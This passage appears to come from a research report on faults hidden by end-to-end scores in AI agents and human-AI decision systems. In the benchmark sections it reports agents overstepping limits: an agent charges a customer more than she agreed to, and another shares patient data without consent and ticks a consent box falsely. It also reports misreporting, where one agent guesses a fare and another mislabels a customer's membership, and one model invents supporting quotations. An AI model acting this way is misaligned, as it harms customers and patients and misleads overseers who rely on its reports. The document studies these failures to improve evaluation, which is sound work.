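Advice on how to recover sometimes worked less well than a neutral reminder. In Gupta's main comparison, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs after a neutral reminder and in 57.4% after a list of unfinished steps with instructions. In the 20 runs where only the neutral reminder led to success, the advised agent gave up after GitLab temporarily refused its request, although it could have tried again. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, which may have encouraged the agent to give up.

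The newer models' results may not carry over to silent faults. Gupta's agents mostly faced explicit errors, and their instructions contained the exact text they had to write. In ToolMaze, recovery was 37.15% lower after silent faults than after explicit ones. *When Tools Fail* also found that as models got larger, their ability to recover improved 3.66 times more slowly than their general performance.

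The fault can also be in the agent's own language model while the tool works correctly. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, simulated memory errors by flipping two bits in one of a model's weights. Some of the damaged models then sent malformed tool calls. The agent could catch the error by comparing its call with the tool's specification or seeing that nothing had changed, and then try again. Two Qwen models completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with malformed calls, and Granite 4.1 did so in 3.3%.

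No agent recovered when the damage made the model repeat a single token until it reached its output limit. These outputs contained no action, so the test ended the run.

Damaged models produced 38% more output on average, which Rubey and colleagues take as evidence that recovery requires much more work. But runs with endless repetition accounted for 96% of the extra output, so the average mostly reflects failed runs. The runs that did recover may have needed fairly little extra output.

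### Wrong results that count as successes

All these recovery rates depend on the grader. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) points out that a grader shown only the task and the answer cannot tell whether a reported temperature is the one the tool returned, or whether the agent called the tool at all. A grader can check the state of the system instead, but this works only if the tools in the test do what they report doing.

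*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) identifies tests that do not work as claimed, including some in MedAgentBench, which evaluates agents on simulated medical records. When an agent asks to add something to a record, the software replies that it has done so but changes nothing. The benchmark's designers described this simplification in their paper, which the agent cannot see. The grader accepts the reply as evidence that the record changed and does not check the record itself. It therefore could not confirm the finding of an agent that reread the record and correctly reported that the entry was missing.

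In τ²-bench, a test with simulated customer service, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the tool rejects requests for suspended lines, but someone had disabled that check in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 sequences of actions in which an agent adds data to a suspended line, and the grader marked all of them as successes. After the researchers restored the check, the grader marked the same sequences as failures.

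The benchmark's reference solutions never add data to a suspended line, so the broken tool may not have affected its published scores. But an agent that tries this scores higher with the broken tool than with the repaired one.

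## Agent runs that end correctly after breaking the procedure

An agent whose tools all work can still reach the right result in the wrong way. Suppose a bank requires its agent to check a caller's identity before changing an address. If the agent skips the check and the caller happens to be the real customer, the bank's records will still be correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the right final state even though the agent skipped a required step, faked one or did something forbidden.

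Only some corrupt successes are cases of masking. In others, nothing compensates for the fault, and the end-to-end metric doesn't measure it. Cao and colleagues give examples of both from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the grader mainly compares the final database with the expected one.

In one airline run, a customer wanted to change to a nonstop flight. The agent, Kimi K2 Thinking, opened the wrong booking and discussed it at length until the customer gave it the right booking number. Later it tried to credit the refund to a travel certificate, which the booking system does not accept for flight changes, and the system rejected the request. The customer and the booking system thus compensated for two of the agent's faults, and the database ended up as expected. (The agent then put the refund on a gift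 card without asking the customer, who had chosen the certificate. Nobody corrected this, but the benchmark's expected solution happened to use the same card.)

In another run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The grader checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. No later step corrected the summary, and a colleague who trusted it might have given her benefits reserved for Gold members. A grader that also read the summary would have caught this fault, but not Kimi's wrong booking, which left no trace in the final result.

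Some corrupt successes happen by chance during the test. In one run, Mistral Large 3 promised to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules did not allow it to cancel. The simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act, so the database stayed unchanged, which matched the test's expected result.

### The gated score

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 attempt each task four times. They then used GPT-5 to judge each transcript on six checks, four on procedure and two on the agent's treatment of the customer. A run's *gated score* is 1 if the agent succeeded at the task and passed all six checks, and 0 otherwise.

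For example, a customer asked Mistral to upgrade a ticket from basic economy to economy. Without looking up the new fare, the agent estimated it at $200, subtracted $131 for the old ticket and quoted a difference of $69. The customer agreed. The new fare was $340, and the agent charged $209 to the customer's gift card, mentioning this amount only afterwards.

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
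| Task success | 1 | The final database was as expected |
| Actions follow the policy | 0 | The agent charged $209 with consent for $69 |
| Statements about the policy are correct | 1 | No violation found |
| Claimed actions match real ones | 1 | No violation found |
| Reported data match the tools' data | 0 | The agent had guessed the new fare |
| The agent respects the customer's wishes | 0 | The customer had agreed to $69 |
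| The agent answers the customer's questions | 1 | No violation found |

The gated score is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0. Cao and colleagues also say the $131 was invented, because the customer had originally paid $161. But $340 − $131 = $209, the amount the system charged, so $131 was probably the correct fare for the old ticket, though the score would still be 0.

Over all runs, the gate removed about a quarter of GPT-5's successes and three quarters of Mistral's:

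| Model and task | Successful runs | Successful runs that pass all checks | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral ranks above Kimi on the ordinary score but below it on the gated score. Gating lowers consistency even more. GPT-5 solved 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without any violation.

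### Patient advocates that skip consent

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks and used a program instead of a judge model to detect violations. It turned 47 real cases of patient advocacy into simulations in which an agent has to obtain something for a patient, such as a new walker, by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The program checks each action as the agent takes it. A run gets a strict pass if the agent achieved all required outcomes, had permission and evidence for what it did, and took no prohibited action.

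Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They reached all required outcomes in 921 runs but passed strictly in only 667, so 28% of the apparent successes broke a rule. The share rose with difficulty:

| Difficulty | Cases | Runs that reached the outcomes | Strict passes | Share that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 | 237 | 212 | 11% |
| Standard | 15 | 365 | 278 | 24% |
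| Hard | 23 | 319 | 177 | 45% |

Part of this rise may come from the definition of difficulty, which counts the permissions an agent still has to obtain, so harder cases tend to have more rules to break. Individual cases also have a large effect, with one accounting for 19 of the 25 rule-breaking runs in the light group.

One hard case concerns a patient who wants a mobility scooter. In the run that Vasudevan and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 asked the patient for permission to contact his doctor's office, and he agreed. It then ticked a box on the consent form to confirm that he had reviewed how to revoke his consent, though it had never discussed this with him. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing a consent that covered only the doctor's office. All 16 runs that reached every outcome in this case falsified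 the consent form.

Runs that broke a rule took six more steps on average than runs in which the same model passed strictly on the same case, so the agents were not taking shortcuts. Not knowing the rules explains only some of the violations. Agents could read a guide to obtaining consent, and permission violations still occurred in 29% of the runs in which they read it, compared with 39% of the runs in which they did not.

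Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but its strict pass rate was 52.5%, the same as that of Grok 4.6, which reached the outcomes in 66.0% of its runs. Kimi K3 drops from fourth place by outcome rate to joint seventh by strict pass rate. With only 47 cases, the order of the top six models is uncertain.

Outcome scores can also hide how much a change to the model harms its performance. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced Muse Spark 1.2's reasoning to the minimum, the share of runs that reached the outcomes fell by 8.5 points, while the strict pass rate fell by 27 points. A developer who made this change to save money and checked only the outcomes would miss most of the drop in the strict pass rate.

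### Trivial violations and mistaken judges

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the agent's runs against them. On τ²-bench, it found violations in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had received a perfect score. A high rate of corrupt success means little, however, if the violations are trivial.

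The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. It occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. Only 12 runs were free of it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have contained it. The figure of 48 therefore says almost nothing about how often the agent did something dangerous. Other violations were rarer and potentially more serious (the counts include failed runs):

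| Violation | Model | Instances | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and tool call together | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 449 | Usually none |
| Arithmetic without the required calculator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | A wrong amount |
| No check that a change took effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | A failed cancellation goes unnoticed |
| No identity check before changing an account | o4-mini | 7 | A stranger changes someone's account |

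Sharma and colleagues ask whether skipping the calculator is a fault when the agent adds $248 and $259 correctly. AgentPex grades violations by severity, whereas Cao and colleagues' gate treats them all alike. The gate marks one Kimi run as corrupt because the agent said that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and left out the exception for cabin upgrades, just as it would if the agent had charged $209 instead of $69. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by risk.

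The violations in BABA-Bench are harder to dismiss. Of the 1,365 permission violations across all runs, 82% concerned the patient's consent, and the most common kind was exchanging patient information without that consent.

The judge can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. Without the other seven, GPT-5's corrupt share on airline tasks falls from 27% to 25% and Mistral's from 78% to about 74%, so false alarms do not explain the result. The check covered no retail runs and could not reveal violations the judge had missed. The simulator also caused some of the individual violations. In four Mistral runs, the agent appeared to break a promise only because the conversation had ended.

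AgentPex has weaker validation. People examined 13 of its reported violations and found all 13 correct, but a tool that was wrong a fifth of the time could still get 13 out of 13. The sample also came from a different group of rules than the one about messages and tool calls.

BABA-Bench does not use a judge model, but it still needs a language model to translate the agents' plain-language requests into actions that the program can check. Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of this translation in the evaluated runs. Their count may also be too low, because the program does not check 134 rules that require judgement about what an agent said.

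The share of successful runs found to break the rules depends heavily on which rules a study checks. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports far fewer violations than Cao and colleagues on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in 1 of 152 successful runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another. It checked the agents' actions against a set of encoded rules. On these tasks, a forbidden change usually makes the final database wrong as well, so the run fails. Cao and colleagues also checked what agents said, and a run can still succeed after a false statement because the statement doesn't change the database. In AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, a successful run can more easily contain a forbidden action, and 71 of 570 successful runs did.

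An agent can also take steps in the wrong order without lowering its final score. *PolicyGuide* (2026) evaluates agents on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench using a checklist written by two of its authors, which requires, for instance, a diagnosis before any repair. An ordinary agent solved the problem and met every applicable requirement in 17.5% of runs. An agent guided through the whole workflow by the paper's system did so in 56.2%.

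*AgentLens* (2026) classifies 10.7% of programming agents' successful runs on software repair tasks as "lucky passes", in which weak work, such as brute-force attempts or an incomplete solution, still passed the tests. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

### Right values from an unopened datasheet

A software setting can also make an agent skip a required step. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that reads technical values, such as a sensor's supply voltage, from manufacturers' datasheets. Their main score measures whether the reported value matches the datasheet. During development, a Qwen model scored perfectly without opening a single datasheet. A setting meant to force its answers into a fixed format had prevented it from calling any tools, so it filled in the values itself and invented quotations to support them. The fault went unnoticed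 until a person read the log of tool calls.

It is unclear how the model got the values right. The more likely source is the prompt, which at that stage of development accidentally included the correct answers. If so, the agent had a second way to get the answers that would not exist in real use. The model may instead have known the values already. In a later test without any datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right value for 7 of 25 items, mostly for the best-documented component, but a newer Qwen model got none right.

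Ye and Lin then wrote two rules to detect such runs from the log. One flags a run in which the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags a run in which it navigated the datasheet but never used the text search or table extraction tools, with which it could have checked the value. To test the rules, they planted 50 silent failures by withholding either the navigation tools or the search and extraction tools from Claude and setting its answer to the correct value. The ordinary score passed all 50 runs. The rules flagged all 50 and none of 207 normal runs with correct values.

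The detection rate was certain to be perfect, because the researchers had removed exactly the tools whose absence the rules detect. The lack of false alarms is more informative, but the 207 runs cover only 25 distinct items, so Ye and Lin calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 11% per item.

The rules also cannot detect whether an agent used what it read. In another experiment, the tools returned either nothing or the contents of the wrong datasheet. Claude and GPT-5.1 mostly declined to answer, but gave a value in 8 of 100 runs, and all eight were wrong. Neither rule can flag such a run, because the agent did call the tools. The benchmark's scoring catches these errors by comparing answers with known values, which an engineer looking up a new component does not have.

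## People who correct a faulty model

In many systems the last stage is a person, who sees a model's output and decides what to do with it. People can compensate for a faulty model at run time, by checking other information, or through learned compensation, by remembering where the model tends to go wrong. In one of the best-documented cases, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault distorted some of the risk scores used by child welfare workers for about a year and a half.

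### A hotline with miscalculated scores

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, workers decide whether to *screen in* the report, meaning that a social worker investigates the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20. In its first version, one statistical model estimated each child's chance of being placed in foster care, and another estimated the chance of a further report. Both used county records, including those on earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. The tool ranked each estimate on the 20-point scale and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, it also labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, which workers could screen out only with a supervisor's approval.

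The main fault was in the database queries that fed the tool. They sometimes returned zero when the records held a different value, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports in which the workers were free to decide. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

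| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

If the workers had relied only on the score, the first two rows would be the same. Whatever score they saw, they also screened in about the same share of the reports that should have been mandatory, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations support their choices. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the underscored ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

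The workers corrected overstated scores less well than understated ones. They screened in 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Below the top band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers allowed for overstatement, so mistaken scores may have led them to investigate some families unnecessarily. The direction of the error can matter in other settings too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high but follow those that were too low for violent offences.

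### Why the results looked normal

The overall screen-in rate was about 45% both before and after the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is because the agency investigates as many reports as its staff can handle. If so, the rate would have stayed near 45% even with random scores, so it could not have revealed the fault.

The outcomes of the investigations had even improved:

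| Outcome of an investigation | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agency accepts the family for services | 18% | 21% |
| Agency connects the report to a case already open | 19% | 23% |
| Neither | 63% | 56% |

The tool worked to some extent, because most scores were close to correct and workers were paying attention to them. The screen-in rate for reports that met the mandatory threshold rose from 58% to 71%. But the workers' corrections also improved these figures, and the totals don't show by how much, so a manager who compared the two periods would have seen only a tool that worked. With correct scores, the share accepted for services might have risen above 21%. The table also leaves out every child whose report the workers wrongly screened out.

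### What the workers had that the tool lacked

The workers could open the county's records without going through the tool, and the values there were still correct. They also knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. A worker who read the records and gave the score little weight would also have screened in more of the families whose scores were too low, because their records contained information that the score didn't reflect. The tool showed only the score, not the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records. The workers could therefore correct individual decisions for months without anyone learning that the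 queries needed repair.

This protection may weaken as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a case study of a child abuse hotline, reports that less-experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Closer agreement does not prove that the newer workers miss more errors, but the recovery rate at an agency with high turnover could fall even if the model stays the same.

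The study has other limits. Most of the errors were mild, and De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not assign errors at random. They also judged the workers against the tool's recalculated score, which isn't the same as the danger to the child. A low-scoring report can deserve an investigation because of what the caller said. The 57% therefore does not mean that the workers recovered from 43% of the false mandatory labels.

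### A racial gap that the final decisions understate

A model can make unsound recommendations even when its inputs are correct. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the same tool would have made alone. The comparison used the recalculated scores from August 2016 to May 2018 and assumed that the tool would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more.

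| Share of all reported children in each group | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would screen in | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Of these, workers screened out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Workers screened in against the tool | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Actually screened in | 61.8% | 52.8% |

(The paper's text gives 29.5% instead of 19.5% for white children in the third row, but only 19.5% fits its totals.)

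If the tool had decided alone, the gap between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. The actual gap was 9 points, compared with 11.3 before the tool. In each group, workers disagreed with the tool-only decision for more than a third of the children, and in both directions, so they were not simply lowering the numbers for Black families.

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's history with public agencies and too little to the allegation itself. One family received a score of 20 after many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of behavioural health services. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating and wanted to screen out the report. Black families in the county tend to have longer agency records, so disregarding high scores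 based on those records narrows the racial gap even if the worker does not intend it. Some workers also said they deliberately allowed for bias in who gets reported.

The groups may differ in actual risk, so the gap alone does not prove a fault. By one measure, the workers made the decisions less accurate. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as accurate if neither happened. The tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and the workers were right for 46.5%. But the tool's developers had trained it to predict outcomes of this kind, while the workers were looking for immediate danger, such as a home without food. The workers also pointed out that separated parents sometimes report each other out of revenge, and that the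 agency's involvement makes a foster placement more likely.

A cut-off of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, but the workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's at all of them. The county then sent updated data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the main results held. The screen-in rate was among the results that changed. In the original paper, it had risen by 9 to 12 points for both groups after the tool arrived, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues found a flat 45%. The two papers select and count cases differently, which may partly explain the flat rate.

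Rittenhouse (2026) reports that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in both screening and removals from the home. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because a score whose recommendations are more unequal can still help make decisions more equal if workers use it selectively. But someone who audited only the final decisions would find the 9-point gap and have no reason to expect a 20-point gap if the county automated them.

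### When a better model makes the team worse

The Allegheny workers could look up each family. People who can't check a model's output this way have to learn from experience when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it in the cases where it is wrong.

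To test this, they hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The correct answers were random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects unaided. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong on every blue square, and workers could discover the rule because they saw the result each time.

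Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A worker who always accepted its answer would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. One who had learned the rule would compute the blue squares and accept the rest, earning 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares. Bansal and colleagues call this a compatible update. Another group got an incompatible update, with errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. This calculation shows what happens to a worker who keeps the old rule, assuming the worst case, in which none of the new errors are on blue squares:

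| Marvin's version | Worker computes | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Cents per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 80% accurate | 20% | 80% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Compatible update, 85% accurate | 20% | 80% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Incompatible update, 85% accurate | 20% | 65% | 15% | 0.2 |

In the experiment, workers with the compatible update earned more than they would have without an update, because they could learn to accept more of Marvin's answers. Workers with the incompatible update earned less than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to discover a new rule, and each mistake cost them 16 cents. Retrained software heads have the same weakness, but people keep learning during use. Marvin's partners could learn quickly because they saw the result of every decision, but a hotline worker may wait months to find out what happened to a child, or never find out.

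Incompatible updates are common in practice. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict repeat offending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The larger training sets made every model better, but the new models got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right, depending on the task and the type of model. The lowest figure came from a simple model of hospital deaths, even though its score for ranking patients by risk had improved from 0.68 to 0.77.

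Developers can reduce such new errors by giving extra weight in training to the examples that the old model got right. If *L* is the ordinary loss on an example, the new loss is (1 + λ)*L* for those examples and *L* for the rest. With a moderate λ, the new models became more compatible and lost little accuracy. Making them much more compatible reduced accuracy further.

The updated Allegheny tool has not used public assistance records as an input since November 2018. Yet in 2021 a caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that families on welfare get higher scores than comparable families with private insurance. That may still be true, because other inputs, such as public mental health records, are related to poverty. Or some workers may still be applying what they learned about the first version to the second.

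### Who catches errors in a team of agents

A person can also supervise several agents at once. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which one scientist and a team of agents mapped films of tiny crystals with an X-ray beam. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialised agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the measurements, chose where to measure next and drew live maps. Afterwards, language models reviewed the complete message record and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

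The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors, depending on the session, and caught 41% to 48%, many of them its own. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, but the mistakes they caught in others' work made up 18% of all errors in the first and third sessions. For the lead agent, the figures were 18% and 22%. In the second session, the scientist's share fell to 8%, and the specialised agents did much of the correcting.

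The scientist often caught errors by looking at the maps. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was 0.01 mm, but the map showed the measured points still on a 0.05 mm grid, because the program did not apply the setting correctly. Checking the setting alone could not have revealed this error. The scientist noticed the pattern, and the agent responsible for choosing the points corrected the program.

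The agents also caught two mistakes by the scientist, who once gave the wrong data folder and once gave a value that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist made only one of the repairs in three sessions.

These shares describe one scientist at one instrument. Human annotators checked samples of the models' labels and agreed with 62% to 86% of the reconstructed chains of events. The record contains only errors that someone eventually caught, so the shares don't show how many went unnoticed.

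### Noticing that something is missing

People can be good at noticing failures but slow to do so. People caught about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant, but the failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days despite 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks. Wu, who runs the system and is its main user, reports that the clues were often simple, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived.

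The 70% figure overstates how much better people are than tests, because a failure that the tests caught immediately never became a silent incident, so it isn't counted. Failures that nobody has noticed yet aren't counted either. The human reader was also sometimes fooled. When a language model call failed in a weekly review job, the program filled the report with leftover headings, and the report looked plausible enough to pass casual reading for weeks.

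Four months later, Wu tried to automate this reader in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026). The program looks for five warning signs taken from earlier incidents, such as error codes in a text meant for the user. If it finds one, a language model examines the text and must quote the evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation that does not occur in the text. This check proved necessary after the model reported a cut in a complete document.

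In tests on past cases, the warning signs detected all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. They detected none of four failures of a new kind. The program reported nothing during 12 days of live use, so Wu gives no accuracy figure for that period. The program and its supporting software also had ten silent failures during development.

Sixteen of the 24 incidents that Wu examined left no text for such a program to read, for example because a job never started. A user can notice that the morning's analysis is missing, which a program that reads only what arrives cannot detect. Checking whether each job has run would catch some of these cases, but someone has to think of adding that check first.

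### When people add little or share the error

People often fail to correct a model even when they have the information to do so, which researchers call automation bias. They may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission), as pilots have done in highly automated cockpits, or act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission). According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on a system, while having to answer for the decision makes them more careful.

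*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. A combination can count as a loss by this measure and still improve on people alone, as it would if people got 70% right, the AI 80% and the two together 77%.

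The losses tended to occur in tasks that required a decision, as the hotline workers' task does. But according to a summary by MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combining people and AI was more promising where people alone outperformed the AI. That situation is the most relevant to a badly broken model, and the average over all experiments is a poor guide to it. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have involved a system comparable to today's.

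People can also lose accuracy by relying too little on a model. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people who used it. Kong and colleagues estimate that the right amount of trust would have added 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama.

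Trusting a model more can do harm if the person and the model use the same evidence. Suppose a caseworker starts with even odds that a child is in danger. An old police record makes danger 4 times as likely, and the details of the call make it 6 times less likely. The correct odds are 4 to 6, or a 40% chance of danger. A tool that uses only the police record gives odds of 4 to 1. If the caseworker treats the tool's estimate as new evidence, the record counts twice and the odds become 4 × 4 to 6, or a 73% chance. The caseworker then investigates because of the tool, even though it added no information.

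Kong and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and show that it can make a team less accurate as the AI gets better. For people who ignore the overlap completely, this can happen when

λ > 1 − β ÷ 2

Here λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the person's trust in the AI, with 1 as full trust. At full trust, the danger begins once λ exceeds 0.5. At the low trust that Kong and colleagues measured (β = 0.285), it begins only at about λ = 0.86. Some distrust can therefore protect people who do not realise how much of the AI's evidence they already have.

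The Allegheny workers could look up the correct values only because the county's records did not also contain the false zeros. When nobody reports a problem, it is missing from both the tool's data and the worker's screen. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues about a 15-year-old with severely damaged teeth who had not been to the dentist in five years. The dentist knew this but had not reported it, which the caseworker attributed to the boy being white.

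## Component tests that can detect hidden faults

In the cases described so far, people found hidden faults by measuring something other than the final score. Their tests differ in how much effort they take and in the kind of masking they reveal, and each can give misleading results.

| Test | What it needs | Masking it exposes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold intermediate labels | Human-checked outputs for a random sample of real cases | Any kind, if the sample includes successful runs | The labels may be out of date |
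| Oracle replacement | Correct outputs to pass downstream | Learned compensation, if correct outputs make the final result worse | A small gain can mean a sound component or strong compensation |
| Fault injection | A way to corrupt outputs, and known final answers | Run-time compensation and prior knowledge | Artificial faults may be easier to notice than real ones |
| Ablation at several strengths | A way to weaken a component gradually | Backups and released opposition | The damage may be unlike any real fault |
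| Blocking the compensating route | Knowledge of the route | Run-time compensation | Another route may stay open |
| Reuse in a second task | Correct answers for that task | Learned compensation and coarse answers | The second task may tolerate the same fault |
| Contracts on outputs | Rules, or fault-free runs from which to derive them | Faults that break a rule, whatever happens downstream | Plausible wrong values pass |
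| Edge sensitivity | Logs of repeated runs | Links that absorb changes | Ignoring an input looks the same as repairing it |
| Records of corrections | A log of every override and retry | Repairs by a person or a downstream component | Few corrections can mean few faults or careless checking |

### Counting errors before the checker corrects them

Suppose the invoice company wants to tell its weaker extractor (wrong on 20% of invoices) from the better one (wrong on 2%). It can count wrong payments or wrong extractor totals. The standard formula for the number of invoices it must test with each version is

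*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The first factor is then about 7.85.

| What the company counts | Weaker version | Better version | Calculation | Invoices per version |
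|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments, *r* = 0.9 | 2.8% | 1.18% | 7.85 × 0.0389 ÷ 0.0162² | about 1,160 |
| Wrong payments, *r* = 0.3 | 14.8% | 2.38% | 7.85 × 0.1493 ÷ 0.1242² | about 76 |
| Wrong extractor totals | 20% | 2% | 7.85 × 0.1796 ÷ 0.18² | about 44 |

At *r* = 0.9, counting the extractor's own errors requires about one twenty-sixth as many invoices as counting wrong payments. The formula is rough when errors are few, and a common correction raises its result from 44 to about 54.

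The correct total on an invoice is also the correct payment, so the company can score both the extractor and the whole system with one label. It only has to save the extractor's total before the checker overwrites it. Some other systems, such as neural module networks, have needed separate labels for their modules' outputs.

### What a deliberate change reveals

The gain from oracle replacement can be small even when a component is very faulty. The table shows the final error with the weaker extractor's totals and with correct totals.

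| | Extractor's totals | Correct totals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line items available (*r* = 0.9) | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.8 points |
| Line items hidden (*r* = 0.3) | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8 points |

Replacing the extractor's totals with correct ones gains only 1.8 points when the checker can see the line items, but 13.8 points when they are hidden from it. The line items had therefore been masking 12 points of extractor error, and a team that tried only the replacement might conclude that the extractor is nearly sound. The column with correct totals serves as a control. The final error did not rise there when the line items were hidden, so hiding them caused no damage of its own.

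A team can block only the routes it knows about. If payments stay correct after the line items disappear, the extractor may be sound, or the checker may be using the printed subtotal and tax.

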